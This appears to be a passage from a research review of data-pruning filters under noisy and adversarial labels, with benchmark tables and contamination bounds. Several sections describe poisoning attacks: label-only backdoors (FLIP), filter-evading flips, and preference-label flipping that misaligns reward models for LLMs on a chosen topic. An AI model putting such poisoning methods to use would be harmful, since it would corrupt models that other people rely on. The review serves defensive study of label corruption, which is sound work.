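| 0.50 | 0.40 | 65.4% | **84.1%** | 69.9% | 78.0% |
| 0.75 | 0.10 | 86.4% | 89.5% | 89.6% | **90.6%** |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 75.7% | **87.2%** | 81.0% | 84.2% |
| 0.75 | 0.40 | 62.1% | **77.7%** | 65.9% | 71.1% |

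A simple calculation shows why AUM overtakes TRV in three of the nine rows. Suppose that mean ranks are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and that the wrong labels fill the top of the ranking, from 1 − ε upwards. TRV keeps a band of width α centred on 0.5, with its upper edge at (1 + α)/2. The band is free of wrong labels as long as that edge lies below 1 − ε, which means

α ≤ 1 − 2ε.

AUM discards only the hardest images, so its subset contains no wrong labels for any α ≤ 1 − ε. With α = 0.75 and ε = 0.25, TRV's band reaches 0.875, while the wrong labels start at 0.75. The overlap is 0.125 of the data set, or 17% of TRV's subset. With the same settings, AUM could in principle keep exactly the correctly labelled images.

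TRV exceeds its limit in four rows of the table, and AUM did better in three of them. In the fourth, with α = 0.25 and ε = 0.40, TRV exceeds its limit of 0.20 only slightly. The calculated contamination there is 10% and the measured value was 19%, but TRV's more informative images still outweighed its extra errors. At a corruption rate of 0.45, the calculated contamination is 30% and the measured value was 31%. By then TRV had fallen to 74.9%, behind AUM, which stayed between 76% and 80% at all rates tested with this keep fraction.

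DR-IS fails at a lower corruption rate than TRV. It matched or beat random selection up to a rate of 0.45, but at 0.50 its subset was 56% contaminated and its accuracy was 5.7 points below random, while TRV was still 7.5 points above. The proxies did not memorize more of the wrong labels as the rate rose, so DR-IS failed because the scores separated right from wrong labels less well.

In the last row of the table, where the filters keep 75% of the data, even a perfect filter would keep some wrong labels. Only 60% of all the labels are correct, so at least 20% of the kept labels must be wrong. AUM's accuracy accordingly dropped from 84.1% at a keep fraction of 0.50 to 77.7% at 0.75.

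The table also shows that the keep fraction matters as much as the score. At a corruption rate of 0.25, the best result was AUM's 87.2% with 75% of the data kept. At 0.40, it was AUM's 84.1% with half kept, about eight points above the DR-IS sampler with the same number of training steps. These are the best of several settings judged on the test set, so they overstate what a defender could expect. A natural rule is to estimate the corruption rate and use AUM to drop roughly that share of the data. The label-free check estimated 23% when the true rate was 25%, so the rule would keep almost the same subset as it would with the true rate. Horváth and colleagues did not test the check and AUM together.

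### Pruning compared with DivideMix

Under 25% high-norm flips, full DivideMix, which relabels suspicious images instead of dropping them, reached 84.8% accuracy, roughly matching the DR-IS sampler. TRV, using a quarter of the data, did slightly better than both at 85.9%. DivideMix took 6,677 seconds to train, compared with about 1,550 for static pruning by DR-IS.

This result does not show that selection generally beats relabelling. DivideMix ran mostly on its default settings, and high-norm flips are difficult for any method that relies on a network's predictions, because the flipped labels belong to the images that are hardest to classify.

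### Human errors

CIFAR-10N replaces synthetic flips with real mistakes. Three people labelled each training image. One label set uses the majority vote, and 9.0% of its labels are wrong. The other, called "worst", uses a wrong label whenever at least one person gave one, so 40.2% are wrong. Horváth and colleagues first trained the proxies and measured how well each score separated right labels from wrong ones. Before training the final networks, they recorded a prediction that on each label set, pruning with EL2N would do worse than random selection and pruning with TRV would do better.

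| Rule, keep fraction 0.25 | Accuracy, 9% wrong | Contamination | Accuracy, 40% wrong | Contamination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 83.4% | 9.1% | 62.3% | 40.4% |
| EL2N | 48.0% | 31.4% | 5.4% | 91.9% |
| AUM | 78.2% | 0.0% | 76.9% | 1.4% |
| DR-IS | 84.3% | 4.2% | 71.4% | 29.8% |
| TRV | 86.5% | 1.7% | 66.8% | 33.5% |

Both predictions held, as did the corresponding ones for the DR-IS sampler. The predictions did not cover AUM, which was ten points better than TRV on the noisier labels. EL2N's accuracy of 5.4% was below the 10% expected from guessing. People tend to confuse the same pairs of classes, so a subset made almost entirely of their mistakes taught the network consistent wrong answers.

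AUM scored about the same with 40% human errors (76.9%) as with 40% high-norm flips (76.8%). TRV scored 80.3% with the flips but only 66.8% with the human errors, which reversed the order of the two filters. Human errors probably have less extreme losses than random replacements, because a proxy that has only imperfectly learned to tell cats from dogs will give some probability to "dog" for a cat. This would move their mean ranks towards the middle, where TRV selects informative examples.

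The corruption-detection AUROC, measured beforehand, correctly indicated which of the two rank scores would prune better. Pruning by high scores works better when this AUROC is low. It was 0.19 for TRV and 0.30 for DR-IS on the majority labels, and 0.41 for TRV and 0.38 for DR-IS on the worst labels. In each case, the score with the lower AUROC gave the more accurate network. But both values on the worst labels were close to 0.5, the AUROC of an uninformative score, which was a reason to be cautious about using either score.

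On the majority labels, none of these subsets was worth using for accuracy alone, because ordinary training on all the data reached 88.7%, two points above TRV. With 40% of the labels wrong, ordinary training ended at 63.7%. Training on the quarter of the data that AUM selected did 13 points better, but that only matched the 77.0% that ordinary training reached in its best epoch.

### Ambiguous labels

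Food-101 tests how filters handle labels that are doubtful but not clearly wrong, because many of its 101 kinds of dish look alike. Horváth and colleagues kept half of the training images and fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. The proxies were linear classifiers on the features of three pretrained networks, instead of small networks trained from scratch. A second experiment added 25% high-norm flips and trained for half as long.

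| Rule, keep fraction 0.5 | Accuracy, original labels | Accuracy, flips added | Added flips in the subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 82.7% | 70.7% | 25% |
| EL2N | 74.2% | 35.5% | 49% |
| AUM | 77.8% | 75.6% | 1% |
| DR-IS | 82.9% | 73.7% | 18% |
| TRV | 81.4% | 75.4% | 9% |

With the original labels, no rule improved meaningfully on random selection. To see what the rules had done, Horváth and colleagues trained another network on the hand-checked test images and flagged the training labels it disagreed with. It flagged 25% of them, mostly because of its own mistakes, so the flags indicate doubtful images more than wrong labels. AUM reduced the flagged share to 7% and EL2N raised it to 44%, and both lost accuracy. DR-IS left it at 25%, which suggests that it avoided losing accuracy by hardly filtering. If many doubtful images carry correct labels, removing them takes away examples a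 network needs to tell similar dishes apart.

Once the data also contained flipped labels, AUM and TRV were practically equal, both about five points better than random selection. EL2N's subset was 49% contaminated, close to the maximum of 50% possible at this keep fraction. A filter that lowers accuracy on ambiguous data can therefore still be worthwhile if the data also contains outright errors, but someone who sees only high losses may not know whether it does.

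### A second benchmark with more rules

The loss-trajectory paper by Qin and colleagues, which introduced AlignPrune, includes a broader comparison based on a ResNet-18. The comparison uses the same two sets of human labels but different code. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 70% of the data pruned, averaged over three runs. The last three rows show dynamic methods.

| Method | All correct | Human, 9% | Human, 40% | Random flips, 50% | Similar classes, 40% |
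|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data | 95.6% | 90.7% | 78.3% | 85.4% | 85.8% |
| Random | 90.2% | 86.6% | 69.0% | 73.8% | 75.3% |
| Small loss | 75.1% | 76.3% | 74.4% | 76.1% | 62.7% |
| Margin | 91.2% | 71.7% | 15.1% | 12.3% | 27.3% |
| GraNd | 78.1% | 52.1% | 10.2% | 8.2% | 28.5% |
| Forgetting | 89.8% | 86.2% | 70.9% | 71.5% | 55.2% |
| Moderate | 87.8% | 84.8% | 66.3% | 47.8% | 55.4% |
| Prune4ReL | 88.4% | 82.2% | 59.7% | 43.5% | 56.1% |
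| Dyn-Unc | 92.2% | 86.3% | 79.6% | 86.8% | 71.4% |
| DUAL | 93.5% | 90.3% | 80.4% | 86.6% | 75.2% |
| New random subset each epoch | 93.0% | 87.4% | 75.9% | 84.6% | 86.8% |
| InfoBatch | 94.3% | 89.9% | 79.4% | 87.0% | 88.3% |
| InfoBatch with AlignPrune | 94.3% | 90.8% | 81.0% | 87.9% | 89.2% |

Absolute accuracies cannot be compared between the two papers, because pruning in this benchmark also shortens training, but the patterns for loss and gradient scores are similar. GraNd, which favours examples with large gradients, collapsed on both sets of human labels, much as EL2N did. Small-loss selection was ten points worse than random selection when 9% of the human labels were wrong and five points better when 40% were, the same reversal as with AUM. Forgetting performed close to random selection on both sets.

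The margin rule here keeps examples whose two most likely classes have nearly equal predicted probabilities, so it doesn't use the given label. It still failed, presumably because a network trained on wrong labels often assigns similar probabilities to the given class and the true one.

Qin and colleagues tested neither DR-IS nor TRV, but some of their baselines use related ideas. Dyn-Unc keeps the examples whose predicted probabilities fluctuate most during training, and DUAL combines that fluctuation with difficulty. Both did far better than scores based on difficulty alone, and with 40% human errors both beat training on all the data. This supports using instability as a signal, although these methods measure it across the epochs of one network rather than across several networks. Moderate keeps examples at a middling distance from the centre of their class, and it did worse than random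 selection in every column shown, so preferring the middle of a ranking is not enough to explain TRV's success. A class centre is unreliable when half the labels used to compute it are wrong, whereas ranking by loss has the advantage that wrong labels gather at one end.

The last column is the most relevant to adversarial corruption. When 40% of CIFAR-10 labels were changed to a similar class, no static filter beat random selection at any of the three pruning levels tested. Horváth and colleagues draw each wrong label at random from the other classes in both their random and high-norm flips, so their synthetic tests do not cover this case. TRV's weak performance on the noisier human labels may have a similar cause.

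Drawing a new random subset at each epoch was 11.5 points better than using a fixed random subset in that column, and it doesn't require scoring the examples. It exposes the network to every image and repeats each wrong label less often than a fixed subset repeats the ones it contains.

It is unclear how the benchmark made its random flips. Its appendix says they changed labels to the next class in order, but a network could hardly reach 85.4% if half of each class carried the next class's label. AlignPrune had a clean reference set that the static filters lacked. To check how much this mattered, Qin and colleagues used the same reference losses to set InfoBatch's threshold, which brought almost no improvement.

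### Pruning together with relabelling

Prune4ReL did worse than random selection in all five columns, but it is designed to choose a subset on which relabelling methods work well, and the table uses ordinary training. When Qin and colleagues added SOP+, a method that learns a correction for each label, accuracy with 40% human errors rose from 59.7% to 84.0% for Prune4ReL, from 79.4% to 87.7% for InfoBatch, and from 81.0% to 87.2% for InfoBatch with AlignPrune. Correcting labels brought larger gains than any change of filter, and it erased AlignPrune's advantage in this setting. There is no row for SOP+ on the full data, so it remains unclear how much accuracy is lost to pruning itself.

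Relabelling can also reduce accuracy. On CIFAR-100 with 80% random label flips and 70% of the data pruned, adding SOP+ lowered InfoBatch's accuracy from 42.4% to 20.5%. With AlignPrune, the drop was smaller, from 42.8% to 30.7%.

### Removing only what a detector flags

A detector that removes only suspected errors has an easier task than a rule that must discard three quarters of the data. Jia and colleagues compare such detectors by the accuracy of a network retrained on the remaining examples. One detector, INCV, trains on part of the data and checks its predictions against the labels in the rest, much like Brodley and Friedl's filters.

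| Random flips | All data | After INCV | After AUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 20% | 75.0% | 89.5% | 90.2% |
| CIFAR-10, 60% | 36.7% | 81.1% | 82.1% |
| CIFAR-100, 20% | 49.6% | 58.6% | 65.5% |
| CIFAR-100, 60% | 23.8% | 43.7% | 53.0% |

The two detectors are nearly equal on CIFAR-10, but AUM is seven to nine points better on CIFAR-100. Cross-checking has to learn each class from only part of the data, which hurts more when there are few images per class, as in CIFAR-100. The figures for AUM and for ordinary training match to the decimal those that Pleiss and colleagues had published, so they are probably not a replication. The comparison does show that AUM's poor results at a keep fraction of 0.25 are due to how much data it had to discard, and are little evidence of how well it finds errors.

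### Larger data and missing baselines

Most of the evidence on larger image collections is for dynamic pruning. Qin and colleagues changed 20% of ImageNet's labels and trained six modern networks, including vision transformers. InfoBatch alone scored 0.5 to 0.9 points lower than training on all the data, while InfoBatch with AlignPrune scored 0.4 to 0.8 points higher. On two sets of web and shopping images with natural label errors, AlignPrune improved InfoBatch by only 0.5 points on average, and SeTa, another dynamic method, collapsed on both.

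Horváth and colleagues calculated that using proxies for DR-IS and TRV would add less than 1% to the compute for training on ImageNet. They did not test whether proxies rank wrong labels as consistently on ImageNet as on CIFAR. All the comparisons in this section use images, and the filters might rank differently on text, where one input can have several acceptable labels.

Horváth and colleagues' 2026 preprint also omits the established methods confident learning, CRUST, Prune4ReL and Active Bias. Confident learning, which Northcutt and colleagues used to find errors in test sets, estimates how often examples of each class are labelled as each other class. It would be an especially useful comparison for human errors and confusions between similar classes, where TRV and most static filters did poorly. But Fang and colleagues point out that it relies on well-calibrated probabilities, which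 networks trained on corrupted labels often lack, and that its cross-validation takes a lot of computation. CRUST looks for examples whose gradients cluster together, so it could keep hard but correctly labelled images that a loss score rejects, although relabelled images that share a pattern might form clusters too. Active Bias favours examples whose predictions are unstable during a single run, so it closely resembles DR-IS but needs no proxies.

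## Adversaries who anticipate the filter

The wrong labels in the previous comparisons came from chance, annotators' mistakes, or an adversary who mislabelled hard images, and nobody had chosen them to get past a filter. An adversary who expects a filter would look for wrong labels that the filter will keep. How well that works depends on how much the adversary knows.

### Four levels of knowledge

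The table orders adversaries by what they know. The rank scores are DR-IS and TRV.

| What the adversary knows | Example | Tested on rank scores? | Tested on other filters? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Random flips | Yes | Yes |
| The data and a surrogate model | High-norm flips, volatile-margin flips | Yes | Yes |
| The scoring rule | Errors placed where the score is low | No | Yes |
| The trained scoring models | Errors tuned to the actual scores | No | In effect, for linear classifiers |

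High-norm flips require a surrogate model, but some defences catch them easily. Horváth and colleagues designed them as the worst case for scores that favour large gradients, so the wrong labels also have very large losses. Small-loss selection left only about 6 of them in a subset of 12,500. Because these errors are unusually easy to detect, a filter's success against them is weak evidence that it would stop an adversary who tries to hide wrong labels.

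A defender can keep the proxies' random seeds secret, but this probably helps only a little. The proxies' loss ranks had a correlation of about 0.75 in the main CIFAR-10 test, so an adversary could predict much of their behavior by training similar ones. Horváth and colleagues tested neither this adversary nor one who has the real proxies.

### Volatile-margin flips

They made what they call a first-order attempt to evade rank disagreement. DR-IS favours images that some proxies find hard and others find easy. If an adversary mislabels images that networks are already unsure about, those images might look like borderline cases.

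The attempt used the flips mentioned earlier, which mislabel the 25% of images with the least stable margins. To measure stability, Horváth and colleagues trained a ResNet-20 on the correct CIFAR-10 labels, saved it every two epochs, and computed the standard deviation of each image's margin over the ten saved networks. High-norm flips would change only 12% of the mislabelled images. Two random quarters of the data would have about 25% of their images in common, so the two attacks mostly target different images.

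| CIFAR-10, 25% of labels wrong | High-norm flips | Volatile-margin flips |
|---|---|---|
| Random quarter | 74.7% | 71.0% |
| EL2N, quarter kept | 9.4% | 6.6% |
| AUM, quarter kept | 79.7% | 72.7% |
| DR-IS, quarter kept | 81.9% | 81.1% |
| TRV, quarter kept | 85.9% | 83.8% |
| All data, uniform sampling | 74.9% | 76.2% |
| All data, DR-IS sampler | 84.5% | 87.4% |

The attempt failed. Across all the corruptions tried on CIFAR-10 at this rate, 3–4% of the labels in TRV's subsets were wrong, as were 7–8% of those in DR-IS's. The DR-IS sampler did better than it had under high-norm flips. The attack hurt AUM most, although AUM's subset contained almost no wrong labels.

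The choice of new labels may explain why the errors were still easy to find. When a network is uncertain about an image, it usually splits most of the probability between the right class and one similar class. Suppose the proxies give a picture of a cat probabilities of about 0.50 for "cat" and 0.45 for "dog", with the rest spread over eight other classes. A random wrong label has a one in nine chance of being "dog", which would give a loss of only 0.80. Any other wrong label has a probability of about 0.006 and a loss of about 5, which puts the picture near the top of every proxy's ranking. Volatile-margin flips therefore test an adversary who chooses the images carefully but assigns the new labels at random.

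### Errors that a proxy can learn

As in the examples of relabelled mushrooms and frogs, a model trained on the corrupted data can learn a consistent error and assign small losses to the wrong labels. Every filter that scores examples with such a model shares this weakness.

An adversary can make a model systematically confuse two classes by changing few labels. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 cats among its 50,000 training images. If an adversary relabels a random fraction p of them as "dog", a proxy will tend to give every cat a probability of p for "dog" and 1 − p for "cat". Its loss is then −ln p on a mislabeled cat and −ln(1 − p) on a correctly labeled one.

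| Cats labelled "dog" | Share of all labels | Loss, wrong label | Loss, right label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 2.30 | 0.11 |
| 30% | 3% | 1.20 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 5% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 7% | 0.36 | 1.20 |

When more than half of the cats are mislabelled, the correctly labelled ones look like the errors. In the last row, the label-free check described earlier would flag the 1,500 correctly labelled cats and none of the 3,500 mislabelled ones, so it would estimate a corruption rate of 3% when the true rate is 7%.

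The adversary needs even fewer labels if the relabelled pictures share a visible feature. Suppose 500 of the cats are sitting on grass and the adversary labels them all "dog", changing 1% of the labels. If the proxies learn this rule, small-loss selection and AUM will tend to keep these images. DR-IS and TRV would treat them as easy examples and drop most of them when the keep fraction is small. This protection is accidental. If the proxies had only half learned the rule, the same images would have middling ranks, where TRV is highest.

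AUM cleaning and other static filters did poorly in earlier tests against patterned errors. Those tests spread the errors over the whole data set, with 40% of all labels wrong. An adversary who confused only one class in CIFAR-10 at the same rate would need to corrupt only 4% of the data set's labels.

### Attacks on classifiers and on data sanitization

Research on adversarial labels predates deep networks. In *Support Vector Machines Under Adversarial Label Noise*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2011) studied support vector machines, which separate two classes by the widest possible margin. They showed that an adversary can subvert learning by manipulating training labels, and proposed correcting the matrix of similarities between examples to make the classifier more robust. A follow-up, *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (2022), looked for the most damaging label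 flips. It assumed an adversary who knows the system and the data perfectly and for whom every label is equally hard to flip, and left adversaries with limited knowledge to future work.

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, studied adversaries who plan for a filter. Data sanitization removes training points that look anomalous before the model is trained. They tested five such filters, which measured:

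- distance from the average of the class,
- distance from that average along the line between the two classes,
- loss under a model trained on all the data,
- distance from the main directions of variation in the data,
- distance from the fifth-nearest neighbour.

Their adversary sees the clean training data and the test set, knows how the defender trains, and may add up to 3% new points with inputs of its choice. The existing attacks they tried had not been designed to evade filters, and none got past these five, but their own attacks did. With 3% poisoned data, the test error of a linear classifier rose from 3% to 24% on the Enron spam data and from 12% to 29% on IMDB film reviews, despite the filters.

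Two of their findings apply directly to selection by score. Poisoned points that lie close together look normal to a nearest-neighbour filter, because each has the others as neighbours. Poisoned points also need not have a large loss, because the model used to measure the loss was trained on them too. Stronger regularization sometimes made matters worse, because the model could no longer fit the few poisoned points separately from the rest. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) similarly attributes the failures of sanitization to the assumption that poisoned points lie far from clean ones.

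These attacks had advantages that an adversary who can only change labels lacks. A regularized linear classifier of this kind has a single best solution, so anyone who knows the data and the training procedure can compute the filter's scores exactly, whereas deep proxies vary with their random seeds. Koh and colleagues' adversary can also invent inputs, even ones a person would find odd, instead of having to find suitable groups among the existing images.

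### Label-only backdoors

An adversary may also want to plant one particular mistake and leave general accuracy almost unchanged. *Label Poisoning is All You Need* (Jha, Hayase and Oh, 2023) showed that changing labels is enough to do this. Its attack, FLIP, creates a backdoor, which makes the network give a chosen wrong answer whenever an image contains a certain visual pattern, called the trigger. FLIP chooses labels for ordinary images, none of which contain the trigger, so that training on them resembles training a network with a conventional backdoor.

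When the adversary changed 2% of the CIFAR-10 labels, the network gave the adversary's chosen label to 99.4% of the test images with the trigger, while accuracy on ordinary images fell by 1.8 points. The attack also worked when the adversary did not fully know the defender's architecture, data or training settings. Most comparisons of filters use test accuracy, which would hardly reveal this attack.

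Labels from another model carry a similar risk. A version of FLIP that changes the probabilities in the labels passed a backdoor on to a second network. When Jha and colleagues instead used a network with a conventional backdoor to label clean images for the second network, the backdoor worked only 0.2% of the time there.

Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, used FLIP to measure how much worse a filter performs when it relies on a network trained on the corrupted labels. They changed 1,500 CIFAR-10 labels, or 3%. In the dog-to-cat attack, 1,416 of the relabelled images were dogs and 1,499 of the new labels were "cat", so about 28% of all dogs were mislabelled. Their filter computes the share of an image's 20 nearest neighbours that have a different label from the image. They varied only the features used to find the neighbours.

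| Source of the features | Corruption-detection AUROC |
|---|---|
| Network trained on the corrupted labels | 0.546 |
| Same architecture, trained on the correct labels | 0.995 |
| DINOv2, an image model trained without labels | 0.967 |

The first and second rows differ only in the labels the network was trained on, so training on the wrong labels had made the features almost useless for finding them. The loss of the network trained on corrupted labels worked somewhat better, with an AUROC of 0.757, but catching 90% of the wrong labels this way would also discard 29,393 correctly labelled images. This network had trained for all 200 epochs, which gave it time to memorize the labels. Proxies stopped at epoch 20 would probably do better, but Dey and Islam did not test them.

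Their best filter compares each image's DINOv2 features with the average features of every class and flags images that fit another class better than the one they are labelled as. It deleted 5–6% of the data. After retraining, the backdoor's success rate fell from 99.7% to 0.2% in an attack that made the model classify trucks as deer, and from 94.7% to 24.3% in the attack on dogs. SPECTRE, an established backdoor defence that uses features from a network trained on the corrupted labels, deleted 20% of the data and left success rates of 1.0% and 51.3%.

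DINOv2 cannot learn the adversary's labels, but it can help only where it already has relevant knowledge. A nearest-neighbour classifier on its features reaches 96.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10. But DINOv2's features might group pictures of an unfamiliar mushroom species without showing whether the species is edible, so they would not resolve the two-worlds ambiguity.

Dey and Islam's results also show that a higher corruption-detection AUROC does not guarantee better protection. On the dog attack, confident learning had an AUROC of 0.959 and the class-average filter 0.951. When each deleted the same number of images, the backdoor still succeeded 67.3% of the time after confident learning, compared with 25.7% after the class-average filter. AUROC depends on pairs from the whole ranking, while deletion removes only the images ranked most suspicious.

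### When the adversary knows the score

Dey and Islam then gave the adversary the filter's features and scoring code. DINOv2 is public, so the adversary can calculate how suspicious each flip would look. With a limit on how many correct labels it could flag, the class-average filter found only 1.4% of the flips chosen to evade it. The cruder nearest-neighbour filter found 58.5% of the same flips. It was also harder to evade, since under the same limit on suspicion the adversary could place only 5 flips against it, compared with 579 against the class-average filter.

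To avoid the class-average filter, the adversary had to give up many of the most effective flips, which cut the backdoor's success rate from about 95% to under 30% before any deletion. Deleting 5% of the data then lowered it to 24.2%, almost the same as the 24.3% that remained when the adversary ignored the filter. The nearest-neighbour filter caught 45% of the flips, compared with 28% for the class-average filter, but lowered the success rate by only about two points more, too little to distinguish from chance over three runs.

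How easily the adversary could evade the filter depended on the classes. Dey and Islam counted the images in one class that could take another class's label and still match at least half of their neighbours. They found 265 dogs that could be labelled "cat" in this way, but no trucks that could be labelled "deer". Even a loose limit on how suspicious the changed labels could look reduced the truck attack's success rate from 99.9% to 1.7%. An adversary who expects a filter is therefore likely to target similar classes. These results come from one data set and one architecture. The adversary also chose only which labels to change, so one who also chose the new labels could do better.

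### Corrupted preference labels

Developers of language models often collect preference labels, each recording which of two answers a person prefers. They can use these labels to train a reward model, which scores answers and guides further training, or they can train the language model on the labels directly, as in direct preference optimization (DPO). Flipping a label swaps the preferred answer with the rejected one.

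Flips confined to one topic form a pattern that a reward model can learn. *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms* (2025) describes an attack that reverses some or all of the preferences on a chosen topic, so that the reward model scores answers on that topic wrongly. If 1,000 of 100,000 comparisons concern one medicine and an adversary flips them all, the data contain no correct preference about that medicine, and a filter based on the reward model's loss would be unlikely to flag them.

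Theoretical work on how many labels an adversary needs to flip is recent. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) analyses attacks that add comparisons to the data and leaves label flips for future work. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) studies the smallest number of flips that steers a reward model to a chosen target, and shows that an adversary can often match the effect of an existing poisoned data set with fewer flips. It also notes that existing defences gave limited protection in earlier experiments.

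*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) finds a simple structure in DPO when the model is log-linear, meaning that the logarithm of an answer's probability is linear in the weights w, up to a normalizing term. Let x be the difference between the features of the preferred and rejected answers, and let m = β(wᵀx − c), where the constants β and c come from the DPO objective. The loss is −ln s, where s = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ). Its gradient is −β(1 − s)x with the original label and βsx with the flipped one. The difference is

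βsx + β(1 − s)x = βx,

which does not depend on w. Changing "cat" to "dog" had a similarly fixed effect on the gradient with respect to the logits. In this simplified setting, an adversary can add up the effects of many flips on the gradient without simulating the training. In a full language model, the features also change during training, so the result does not carry over exactly.

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) tested defences on simulated label flips. On one safety data set, a correction for label noise raised the share of variance that the reward model explained from 64% to 71%. Tests on simulated noise do not show how a method would handle an adversary who knows the method. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) addresses adversaries more directly, with versions of DPO designed to withstand a limited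 number of flips, including adversarial ones.

Several reward models could in principle filter preference data the way several proxies filter images. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), identically trained reward models gave different scores to the same answers, partly because of limited data and randomness in training. According to *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026), developers use such disagreement to penalize uncertain rewards and to choose which comparisons people should label. Neither use removes wrong labels from the data.

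*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a filter that keeps a preference label when two reward models agree with it and flips the label when they dispute it. The paper reports that human judgement agreed with 69–72% of the kept labels and 57–61% of the flipped ones, depending on the reward model. The agreement for flipped labels is not far above the 50% expected by chance, and the errors were natural ones. No published experiment seems to have tested whether filtering with several reward models removes preferences that an adversary has flipped.

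A filter that uses several reward models to find false labels may not catch preferences flipped on only one topic. Models trained on the same flipped preferences would all learn the same mistake, so they would agree with the false labels and with each other. The filter would be more likely to catch the flips if its models learned from different groups of annotators, because an adversary who controlled one group could not mislead the models trained on the others.

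## Bounds on the contamination of the kept subset

The contamination figures so far are measurements by people who had a record of which labels were wrong. Someone selecting real training data has no such record and would instead want a proof that at most a certain share of the kept labels is wrong. The most general proof of this kind holds for any score and any corruption, but it depends on a number that nobody can compute without the record. Other proofs don't need the record but make assumptions about the errors, the model or the data.

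### Counting pairs

Horváth and colleagues bound a subset's contamination in terms of A, the corruption-detection AUROC of the score used to select it. The subset consists of the αN examples with the highest scores, where N is the size of the whole data set. Let c be the fraction of the whole data set that is both kept and wrongly labelled, so that the subset's contamination is c/α. This selection divides the data into four groups, with these sizes as fractions of N.

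| | Kept | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | c | ε − c |
| Right label | α − c | 1 − ε − α + c |

There are ε(1 − ε)N² pairs of one wrong and one right example. The wrong example has the higher score in a fraction A of these pairs, and the right example does in the remaining 1 − A.

Every kept example scores higher than every example left out, so the subset alone fixes the order of some pairs. When the right example of a pair is kept and the wrong one is left out, the right one scores higher. There are (α − c)(ε − c)N² such pairs, and they cannot outnumber all the pairs in which the right example scores higher:

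(α − c)(ε − c) ≤ (1 − A) · ε(1 − ε).

When the wrong example is kept and the right one is left out, the wrong one scores higher, so

c(1 − ε − α + c) ≤ A · ε(1 − ε).

The first inequality limits the contamination from below and the second limits it from above.

In the toy set of 20 examples, 5 labels are wrong, the rule keeps the 5 highest-scoring examples, and the wrong example scores higher than the right one in 70 of the 75 pairs. If the subset held only two wrong labels, the three right examples inside it would each score higher than the three wrong ones outside. That would make 9 pairs in which the right example scores higher, but there are only 5. If the subset held all five wrong labels, the wrong example would score higher in all 75 pairs. The AUROC therefore implies that the subset holds three or four wrong labels, and the actual number is four.

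The AUROC alone cannot give a tighter bound, because some ranking reaches each limit, up to rounding. The ranking for the lower limit puts the wrong labels that are kept at the top, then the right labels that are kept, then the wrong labels left out, and then the right labels left out. A right example then scores higher than a wrong one only in the pairs counted above. Swapping the two kept groups with each other, and the two left-out groups with each other, gives a ranking that reaches the upper limit.

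### When the subset is cleaner than a random one

A random subset has c = αε on average. Both left-hand sides then equal α(1 − α) · ε(1 − ε). As c grows, the first product shrinks and the second one grows. Suppose that

A ≥ 1 − α(1 − α).

The right-hand side of the first inequality is then at most α(1 − α) · ε(1 − ε), so the first product is no larger than it would be for a random subset. That is possible only if c is at least αε, which means the subset is no cleaner than a random one. By the same argument with the second inequality, the subset is no dirtier than a random one if

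A ≤ α(1 − α).

The corruption rate cancels out of both conditions. For a keep fraction of 0.25, the thresholds are 0.8125 and 0.1875 whether 1% or 40% of the labels are wrong.

The size of the contamination does depend on the corruption rate. When α and ε are both 0.25, as in the main CIFAR-10 test, solving the two inequalities for c gives

0.25 − √(0.1875 · (1 − A)) ≤ c ≤ √(0.0625 + 0.1875 · A) − 0.25,

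where c also has to lie between 0 and 0.25. The mean loss rank had an AUROC of 0.977. This puts c between 0.184 and 0.246, and dividing by 0.25 gives a contamination between 74% and 98%. The next table sets the allowed range for each score beside the contamination that Horváth and colleagues measured.

| Score | AUROC | Allowed contamination | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss under one proxy | 0.929 | 54–95% | 77% |
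| Mean loss | 0.976 | 73–98% | 87% |
| Mean loss rank | 0.977 | 74–98% | 87% |
| DR-IS | 0.254 | 0–33% | 7% |
| TRV | 0.18 | 0–24% | 4% |

The bound explains failure much better than success. Wrong labels outscore right ones in 97.7% of pairs, which is enough to show, without any experiment, that keeping the top quarter gives a mostly mislabelled subset. TRV's AUROC, however, guarantees only that at most 24% of the kept labels are wrong, which is barely better than random selection.

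The gap between 24% and 4% arises because the upper limit has to allow for a ranking in which about 9,500 correctly labelled images come first, then about 3,000 mislabelled ones just inside the cutoff, then 28,000 correctly labelled ones, and the other 9,500 mislabelled ones last. Real scores do not concentrate errors just inside the cutoff like this, but such a ranking is consistent with the AUROC. A score would need an AUROC of about 0.034 or less to guarantee at most 5% contamination here.

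Small-loss selection comes closer to such a guarantee than TRV. Reversing a ranking turns an AUROC of A into 1 − A, so keeping the quarter of the images with the *smallest* mean losses corresponds to an AUROC of 0.024 and a contamination of at most 3.5%. This subset is cleaner than TRV's but, as in the earlier comparisons, it is not a better training set.

The product α(1 − α) is largest at a keep fraction of one half, where it equals 1/4. An AUROC strictly between 1/4 and 3/4 therefore does not settle the comparison with random selection at any keep fraction. DR-IS has an AUROC of 0.254, just inside this range. TRV's AUROC of 0.18 is low enough to settle the comparison for any keep fraction from 0.24 to 0.76.

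Using more proxies can bring DR-IS below the threshold of 0.1875. With 10% high-norm flips, its AUROC fell from 0.28 with two proxies to 0.13 with 32, and dropped below the threshold at 16. TRV was below it with two. More proxies made the mean rank worse, raising its AUROC from 0.90 to 0.98. Sixteen proxies of the usual size would add roughly 11% to the training compute, compared with about 2% for three.

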